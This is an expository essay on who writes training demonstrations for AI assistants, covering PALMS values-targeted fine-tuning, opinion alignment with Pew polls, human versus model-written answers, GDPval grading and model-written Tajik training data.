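### Eighty answers that changed GPT-3

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 demonstrations. They worked in several steps:

1. They chose eight sensitive categories, including health, politics, relationships and terrorism.
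2. They wrote down the position that the model should take on each. On politics, for instance, it should be nonpartisan "unless undermining human rights or law".
3. They wrote 80 questions. Ten addressed categories in which the model had done badly, and 70 covered broad subjects such as history, technology and government policy.
4. They hired a professional writer to answer the questions in 40 to 340 words each. For the ten targeted questions they gave the writer an outline of what to say. For the others they checked the answers and changed any that didn't fit their positions.
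5. They trained the model on the answers for two passes.

To test the result, they wrote 40 new questions, five in each category, and had every model answer each one three times. Three evaluators, who didn't know which model had produced an answer, rated how well it matched the intended position from 1 to 5. The table shows average ratings for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters.

| Category | Before | After |
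| --- | --- | --- |
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The average rise was about one point. Solaiman and Dennison also trained a control model on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia that were well written but took no particular position. Its answers were less toxic than GPT-3's but more toxic than those of the model trained on the 80 answers, so the quality of the writing explains only part of the change. Larger models changed more than smaller ones. On most tests of ability, such as arithmetic and completing sentences, the fine-tuned model scored within 1% of the original.

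Each row of the table is based on only 15 answers per model, so small differences between categories mean little. The largest gain may also be partly due to similar questions in training. One demonstration explained that beauty is subjective and varies between people and cultures. When asked who the most beautiful person is, the trained model replied that it depends on whom you ask. But Solaiman and Dennison report that 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart among the demonstrations, so the model must have applied the positions more widely. They suggest that it drew on text in GPT-3's training data that already expressed similar attitudes.

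If they are right, a few demonstrations can select an attitude while the base model fills in the details, including some that nobody intended. The trained model answered no when asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, then defended soldiers who kill civilians for a greater good, which was not among the positions.

The experiment shows how much influence written instructions can have. The writer supplied the wording, but the researchers had decided that beauty was subjective and that a question about a scar should be referred to a doctor. A writer who disagreed could have written the same ten outlined answers. But Solaiman and Dennison used only one writer and don't report that person's opinions, so the results can't show whether the writer's own views affected the answers, particularly the 70 written without an outline. Not all of these were on neutral subjects, and one of the broad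 questions was why San Francisco doesn't build more housing.

*The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of conflicting values in GPT-3, argues that a project like this also needs to consider the values of its engineers and, above all, of the people who evaluate the output. Surge AI recruited this project's evaluators, of whom 74% were White and none was over 54. They didn't write anything, but the researchers used an earlier round of evaluation to decide where the training set needed more examples. If an evaluator saw nothing wrong with an answer, the researchers could therefore miss a topic that needed them.

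### Text from people who hold different views

Testing whether writers pass on views that nobody asked them to express would require training models on the ordinary work of politically distinct groups. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) did something similar with news in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*. They adapted language models to particular online, television or radio sources and asked them survey questions about COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The models' answers helped predict how the audiences of those sources had responded to national surveys, and the predictions were better for people who followed the news closely.

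This is good evidence that fine-tuning can pass on an outlook present in the text. But news reports constantly discuss the subjects of such surveys, while most demonstrations do not. If a conservative and a liberal each write a hundred recipes and cover letters, a model will find far fewer signs of a political outlook in them than in a year of broadcasts.

To measure how writers' political views affect the model, a developer could recruit conservative and liberal writers, give half of each group detailed guidelines and the other half none, and assign everyone the same prompts. The developer would then fine-tune four copies of one base model, one on each set of answers, and ask each copy the same political questions. If the two copies trained on guided answers agreed while the two trained on unguided answers differed, the guidelines would have outweighed the writers' own views.

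### Comparing models with opinion polls

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared the opinions of finished models with those of the American public. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls, which also record each respondent's politics, income, religion and other traits. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each option, such as 60% for A and 25% for B, rather than a single answer. They could then compare this distribution with the distribution of answers from the public, or from any of 60 groups.

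Their score for how well two distributions match is

$$\mathcal{A}(D_1,D_2;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{WD}(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

Here Q is the set of questions, D_1(q) and D_2(q) are the two distributions of answers to question q, and N is the number of options. WD, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps answers have to move along the scale of options to turn one distribution into the other. Moving from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" is one step, and moving from "a great deal" to "not at all" may be three. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible.

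The table shows scores for davinci, a base model from OpenAI, and text-davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI trained with human feedback and reinforcement learning. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
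| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

OpenAI's tuned model matched every group in Santurkar and colleagues' table less well than the base model did, including liberals. Its match with liberals fell less than its match with conservatives, and the best-matched group changed from moderates to liberals. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's tuned models shifted towards people who are liberal, well educated and well paid, but this is true only of how the groups rank against each other.

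The general decline occurred because text-davinci-003 usually gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option. For example, it approved of President Biden with near certainty, although many Democrats did not. The score penalizes this heavily. Suppose that 40% of a group choose A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D. A model that always chooses A, the group's most common answer, scores 0.67, the same as a model with the reverse distribution (10% A, 20% B, 30% C and 40% D). Santurkar and colleagues also compared the model with exaggerated versions of each group's opinions, in which the most common answer dominated, and found that it was close to the versions for liberals and moderates. They describe the result as almost a caricature of those groups.

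The leaning also varied by subject. Even the tuned models that were liberal overall came closest to conservatives on religion. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models, so human feedback doesn't always produce the shift that OpenAI's models showed.

### Why the polls don't reveal the demonstrators' views

Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups whose opinions OpenAI's tuned models matched best somewhat resemble its contractors. Both were well educated, and the survey of contractors included no one over 65, an age group that all nine models represented poorly. But the researchers warn in a footnote that this doesn't show what the contractors' opinions were, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the people or data behind the models it sold.

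As with overused words, comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of later training. OpenAI may also have changed the base model. The resemblance is incomplete, since most of the contractors who gave a nationality were not American and the polls cover only Americans. Nobody asked the contractors how they voted, and a Bangladeshi graduate may not share an American graduate's politics.

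The method has limits even as a way to describe the models. People rarely ask an assistant multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks a side on one may give a balanced answer in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the leaning would carry over to conversation. All nine models date from before 2023, so the scores don't describe current assistants.

Chalkidis argues that more recent models show clear Western ideological biases and that training all assistants towards the same few objectives may reduce cultural differences. But his 2025 survey covers what developers disclose and doesn't measure the opinions expressed in their models' responses.

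### A more varied pool

The strongest reason to vary the demonstrators is that people notice different things. A writer who uses a wheelchair may be the only one on the team to notice that a travel itinerary is impossible, and a Muslim writer may be the only one to notice that an answer about Islam is insulting. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* argues that a labeler team should include members of the groups the models will affect. OpenAI's later paper suggests giving a minority group's judgement extra weight when a text affects that group most. Both recommendations concern people who judge answers, but writers need the same knowledge.

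The main objection is that variety among writers may not produce a varied assistant. If the writers all follow the same guidelines, their differences disappear from the answers that the guidelines cover. If they don't, a user who asks about abortion gets one writer's view or another's more or less by chance, unless later training pushes the model towards a single answer.

A small team can't represent many groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a randomly chosen team of 40 has a 45% chance of including nobody from it. An open invitation doesn't solve this either, since the volunteers for Aya and OpenAssistant were mostly male.

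A varied pool of writers therefore seems more useful for catching mistakes and blind spots than for deciding what an assistant should say about a controversy. A developer could assign prompts about a community to its members, and ask writers who disagree about a policy to produce one answer that they all consider fair.

### A published specification

If instructions can outweigh a writer's own views, who writes the instructions may matter more than who follows them. A developer could publish its positions and train any competent writer to apply them. Users could then see those positions and object to them, which they can't do with the unstated opinions of 40 contractors. Solaiman and Dennison published their positions with a reason for each, so readers can see and disagree with, for example, their decision to oppose non-conventional medicine as an alternative to medical treatment.

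But publishing a specification doesn't give the people who wrote it the right to decide for everyone. Solaiman and Dennison say that no single entity can hold the power to decide what behaviour is appropriate for all models, and that their own positions reflect American law and institutions. In the documents Chalkidis examined, nearly every developer aimed for helpful, harmless and truthful answers. However, developers often didn't make clear who had chosen those aims, and rarely explained which should take priority when they conflict.

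Writers can also interpret a short specification differently. Two writers could both accept that an assistant should be nonpartisan except where human rights are at stake, then disagree about whether abortion is such a case. A developer can add examples and rulings as such disputes arise, but writers who work alone may not discover that they disagree. Having several people with different politics answer the same sample of contested prompts would show where the wording is too loose.

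### Different assistants for different publics

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper concludes that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. It suggests training models that can represent particular groups, so that people with different values can use different ones. The success of fine-tuning on 80 demonstrations makes this look practical. A church, a trade union or a national broadcaster could write its own set instead of accepting a compromise that suits none of them.

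However, the base model's training data may be a bigger obstacle than the price of the demonstrations. Solaiman and Dennison warn that their method may work less well for cultures that are poorly represented in that data, and these cultures most need an assistant of their own. Santurkar and colleagues tried a cheaper method, prompting a model to answer as a member of one of 22 groups. Most models then matched the group's views somewhat better, but the groups that a model had matched poorly before generally remained behind the others. Fine-tuning might do better than prompting did.

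The strongest objection to separate assistants is that, even if the technique works perfectly, someone has to speak for each public, and a majority within a church or a country can silence its own dissenters just as a developer can. Santurkar and colleagues warn that an assistant that only confirms what its users believe could also deepen political divisions. And people who never chose an assistant are still affected by its influence on their neighbours, doctors and fellow voters. Separate assistants make most sense where a difference concerns only the user, such as how to plan a wedding or address an older relative. They are a poor way to settle questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as who won an election or whether a vaccine works.

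## Do people still write better demonstrations than models do?

Touvron and colleagues at Meta checked 180 examples in 2023 and were surprised to find that their fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the contractors'. They give no win rate. The model had learned from the same contractors, so successful supervised fine-tuning should make its answers match theirs. The check showed that more answers from those contractors would teach the model little, but someone else might still write better ones.

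Meta's team still drew a broader conclusion, that supervised data "may no longer be the gold standard." Many of them had begun the project preferring demonstrations to comparisons, because a demonstration gives the model something to learn from at every token. They came to think that a model trained on demonstrations learns from the worst writers as well as the best, and can't write better than the best. They argued that comparisons avoid both problems, because people differ less in judging answers than in writing them, and can recognise a good answer they couldn't have written.

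Meta kept fine-tuning on demonstrations but had its largest Llama 2 model write them instead of contractors. The model produced several answers to each prompt, a reward model trained on people's comparisons picked the highest-scoring one, and Meta fine-tuned on the selected answers much as it had on the contractors' work. If the reward model ranks answers correctly, the best of K answers falls on average at the K/(K + 1) point in the model's own range of answers, which for ten answers is the 91st percentile. Meta also fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 models on the largest model's selected answers.

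### The same questions, answered by people and by models

One direct test is to fine-tune separate copies of a model on human-written and model-written answers to the same questions. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) did this with two small assistants, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. The human answers came from existing datasets of mathematics, common-sense questions and programming, and GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the model answers. Each training set had 1,000 examples, except the two programming sets, HumanEval (82) and MBPP (374). The table shows the percentage of new questions each model answered correctly.

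| Task and model | Before training | People's answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Mistral | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Llama | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| Competition algebra, Mistral | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| Competition algebra, Llama | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| Common sense, Mistral | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
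| Common sense, Llama | 59.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| HumanEval, Mistral | – | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| HumanEval, Llama | – | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.0 |
| MBPP, Mistral | – | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 |
| MBPP, Llama | – | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |

Training on model-written answers gave better results than training on people's in 19 of the 20 comparisons, though several of Llama's gains are too small to distinguish from chance. In mathematics, people's solutions taught the models almost nothing and also lowered their scores on other tests. Mistral's score on school mathematics fell from 41.3% to 26.4% after training on people's algebra solutions, but rose to 55.3% when it was trained on GPT-4's instead.

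Ren and colleagues explain the advantage by familiarity, which they measure with perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

Here y is an answer of |y| tokens to the question x, and p_θ is the probability that the model gives each token before any fine-tuning. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of one half, and 10 if every token has a probability of one tenth. For both assistants, the answers written by GPT-4 and Claude had much lower perplexity than those written by people.

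Extra detail doesn't explain the advantage of training on model-written answers. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 write longer, step-by-step solutions and also expand people's solutions in their original style. Mistral scored 30.2% on algebra after training on GPT-4's ordinary answers, 23.9% with its longer ones and 22.3% with the expanded human ones, which were the longest of all. These scores don't prove that familiarity explains the advantage, though. Li and colleagues credited a similar advantage to consistency, which is hard to separate from familiarity because they also measured it partly by how well a model could predict the answer.

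The human answers were also a weak comparison. One algebra solution consists of a formula, the word "OR" and a second method in two sentences. That is enough for a pupil checking their work, but a paid demonstrator would have been told to explain every step. Both of the models being trained were already assistants, so a chatbot's phrasing was probably closer to their own output than to a base model's. The experiment shows that GPT-4's answers were better than terse existing solutions for training small assistants, but not whether they were better than answers a specialist would write for the purpose.

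Newer comparisons of this kind appear to be rare. Researchers now tend to assume that a model will write the answers, and they study who should write the prompts. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 49,052 examples, using either prompts that people had typed to chatbots or prompts that a model had invented. The same model answered both sets. Llama scored 6.20 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, when trained with the human prompts and 5.61 when trained with the invented ones. With 300,000 examples from each kind of dataset, the scores were much closer, at 6.54 and 6.40. People may therefore still write more useful prompts than models do, even where models' answers are at least as useful as theirs.

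### Professionals against models in blind grading

Existing solutions to school problems are weak evidence of what a good professional can do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding comparison, which OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations. The professionals who supplied the work had an average of 14 years' experience and had passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each submitted a request like one a client might send, along with the finished document, spreadsheet or design that fulfilled it. A task took a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation compared the professional's work with a model's without being told which was which.

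In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results call for caution because OpenAI designed the test and published its own models' scores, although in 2025 it ranked a competitor's model first. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* warns that the announcement's figures are comparable only to a limited extent, mainly because several other tests lack scores for competing models.

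At face value, professionals' work was clearly better in only 15.1% of GPT-5.5's comparisons, and some of that may be noise. In 2025, two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time. Suppose there are no ties and each grader independently picks the better piece of work with probability a. Then

$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.71$$

which makes a about 0.82. A model whose work was always better would still lose about 18% of its comparisons to graders like these. Agreement is presumably higher when one piece is much better than the other, so this is only a rough guide, but a score of 84.9% is already near the limit of what such grading can measure.

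The test also suits models in some respects. Each request contains everything needed to do the job, whereas a working professional often has to find out what the client wants. The test also excludes work that depends on proprietary software, personal data or conversations with colleagues. The grading wasn't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name, so some graders could probably tell they were reading a model's work and may have marked it up or down as a result.

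In fiction, whether people write better than models depends on what the model was trained on. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared passages by AI with passages by people trained in creative writing programmes. When the researchers fine-tuned the AI on good books rather than just prompting it, expert readers' preference for the AI on writing quality rose by about 45 percentage points, and both experts and ordinary readers then preferred its passages. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that had given the AI away. The AI learned to beat the trained writers from books by other people, so the experiment is also evidence that human text is valuable training material.

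### Why a winning answer may teach less

A judge compares two answers as finished products, but a developer needs to know how much a model will improve by copying them. These can come apart. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, had three assistants answer about 250,000 prompts that people had typed to chatbots, then trained smaller models on the results. They compared three ways of producing the answers:

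- **Plain:** the assistant answered once.
- **Best of five:** it answered five times, and a separate model chose the answer it rated highest.
- **Contrastive:** at each step the assistant chose the token whose probability had risen most between its base version and its finished version, out of those that the finished version considered plausible.

The contrastive method is meant to emphasise what assistant training added and leave out what the base model would have written anyway. A separate model judged the contrastive and plain answers to be about equally good. Yet training on contrastive answers helped the smaller models more than training on plain answers, or even on the best of five. On WildBench, which uses GPT-4o to grade responses to 1,024 real requests, the smaller models averaged 45.3 after training on plain answers, 46.6 with the best of five and 48.9 with contrastive answers (calculated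 from the nine pairs of teacher and learner).

Models wrote all these answers, and a language model graded the results, so the study doesn't compare people with models. It shows that two sets of answers judged similar in quality can differ in how much a model learns from them.

There is a more basic reason why a model's victories don't make it its own best teacher. Suppose that a model writes demonstrations for itself at a temperature of 1 and nobody selects among them. The average change that SFT would make to its parameters is then zero at the outset:

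$$\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The symbol ∇_θ stands for the rate of change as the parameters vary. The first step works because the derivative of a logarithm divides by the probability, which cancels the weight in front. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so their sum can't change. This holds even for a model that beats professionals 85% of the time. To improve, the model needs something from outside its own unfiltered output, such as a checker that rejects wrong answers, a better teacher or a person.

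A developer with a small model can use a stronger model to write demonstrations, as Ren and colleagues did and as the s1 project did with Gemini's solutions. The developer of the strongest model doesn't have that option, so the tasks on which professionals still win matter far more to it than the average score. On those tasks, a human demonstration contains something the model doesn't already do. Even if professionals win only 15% of the time, it may make sense to hire them for the kinds of prompts on which they win, though not for every prompt.

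### What a model-written set loses

Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, classify training answers as coming from expert writers, a larger model or a model's attempts to improve itself. They define learning from a larger model as reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and learner, so the ideal learner copies the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. Different writers make different mistakes, and sampling the trained model at a low temperature can partly remove them, but any mistake a single teacher makes often will recur throughout the training set.

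The choice of teacher model matters, and a larger one is not always better. In Ichinose and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.3 on WildBench after learning from the plain answers of Gemma 3 27B. It scored 42.3 with answers from the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 44.0 with answers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. A developer would have to try several teachers to find out which works best.

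Sameness is harder to see because each model-written answer may look fine on its own. Xu and Malkin compared survey answers from people they suspected of using chatbots with answers from everyone else. On a question about drone footage, the suspected chatbot answers were longer (a median of 31 words, against 12) and covered more themes (four, against one), so a reviewer reading them one at a time might well prefer them. But they were more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.535, against 0.347 for the others. Only 11.1% of them mentioned wanting the footage deleted, compared with 29.6% of the others. These answers were opinions, not demonstrations, but a training set written this way would under-represent people's most direct request.

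Repeated self-training can also weaken skills that nobody is testing. For several rounds, Meta trained each version of Llama 2-Chat only on selected answers from the version before. By the third round, the model had got worse at writing rhyming lines. Touvron and colleagues report that adding the best answers from all earlier versions largely fixed the problem, though they give no figures.

Vendors cite a more drastic version of this worry, model collapse, in which models deteriorate as they train on other models' output. According to 凤凰网, all the data companies strictly forbid their workers to use AI, because they sell verified human expertise. That gives them an obvious interest in the warning. It applies much more to repeated rounds of unchecked copying than to one round of filtered answers, and Ren and colleagues' results show that a single round can help a good deal. The ban makes sense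 even without any risk of collapse, because a developer that wants a chatbot's answer can get one without paying an expert's hourly rate.

### Where people still demonstrate

People still have an advantage where a model can't yet do the task reliably enough to show another model how. Using a computer was such a task in 2025. A model that operates ordinary software has to find the right button on a crowded screen, and one wrong click can spoil everything that follows. Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, describe how they built a dataset, GroundCUA, to teach this skill:

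1. A data-labelling company's trained annotators invented everyday tasks in 87 desktop programs, such as editing a spreadsheet, and carried them out. They recorded over 10,000 demonstrations.
2. The researchers kept the image of the screen just before each action.
3. Annotators drew a box around every visible element and labelled it, 3.56 million in all.
4. A model turned the labels into instructions, such as "Open a new tab".
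5. The researchers trained their own models on 700,000 pairs of an instruction and the place on the screen it referred to.

Software can collect screens automatically, but it tends to favour elements with text and miss small icons. In GroundCUA, the average element covers 0.13% of the screen, which on a typical image is a square about 51 pixels wide. Models trained on it outscored others trained on far more data, including JEDI, whose developers used 9 million examples. The datasets differ in many ways besides who made them, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using people instead of software. People also didn't do all the work. A model wrote the instructions, and in tests on longer tasks OpenAI's o3 planned the steps while the trained model only found where to click.

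AI companies also still pay people to write in fields where work can't be checked automatically. 凤凰网 reports that a writer named Chris lost his work on a television series after the production company began drafting episodes with ChatGPT. He then accepted an offer to write a science-fiction screenplay for a large AI company. A model trained mainly on model-written scripts would pick up the habits of those scripts. GLM-5's developers added experts' answers to its training for a similar reason.

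Developers no longer always use human writers for languages with little text online, and a Tajik chatbot is one example. These languages would seem to need human writers most, because models are weakest in them. In 2023 and 2024, the Aya volunteers wrote demonstrations for such languages by hand.

### From writing answers to checking them

*Soro* (Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for schools in Tajikistan, with a pilot in 100 of them. Good Tajik questions and answers are scarce online, so the developers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write all 40,000 training answers in the style of a friendly teacher. They gave it passages from Tajik textbooks, Wikipedia and other references, so people's writing still supplied much of the content.

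Native speakers then audited several hundred examples, drawn in proportion from each subject. They checked for factual errors, unnatural Tajik, the wrong tone, invented content, and traces of another language, and corrected or removed the bad examples. The developers report a low defect rate without giving the number. An audit of this size can measure the quality of the set but hardly improve it. If reviewers read 400 examples and 2% of the whole set is faulty, they would fix about 8 faulty answers and leave 792. A developer who found that too many would have to change the way the model writes or pay people to read everything.

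Soro, which was built from Gemma 3, did substantially better in Tajik than Gemma 3 models of the same size. But the developers had first trained it on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik text, so the improvement can't be credited to the 40,000 answers alone. The reviewers saw only what Gemini had written, so their audit can't show whether Tajik teachers would have chosen different examples or explained them differently.

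The time involved explains much of the shift from writing to checking. In GDPval, doing a task took a professional seven hours on average, while comparing two finished versions took a little over one. If a professional spends an hour reviewing a model's attempt and does the task from scratch whenever the attempt fails, the expected time per usable answer is

$$1+7f$$

hours, where f is the share of attempts that fail. With a failure rate of 15% this is about two hours. With 50% it is four and a half, and above 86% it would be quicker not to ask the model at all. The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every failure, which is optimistic. But it suggests why the same profession might write demonstrations one year and correct them the next, as models improve.

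A rubric can reward attempts that are better than the expert's own, so it avoids the ceiling that Meta described. It also provides the outside selection that a model can't get from its own unfiltered answers. Rubrics need checking too, and some of the workers 凤凰网 describes are paid to grade them.

Meta's comparison with painting applies better to writing poems than to recommending drug doses. In medicine, law or Tajik grammar, most people who can check a model's answer could also have written the demonstration.
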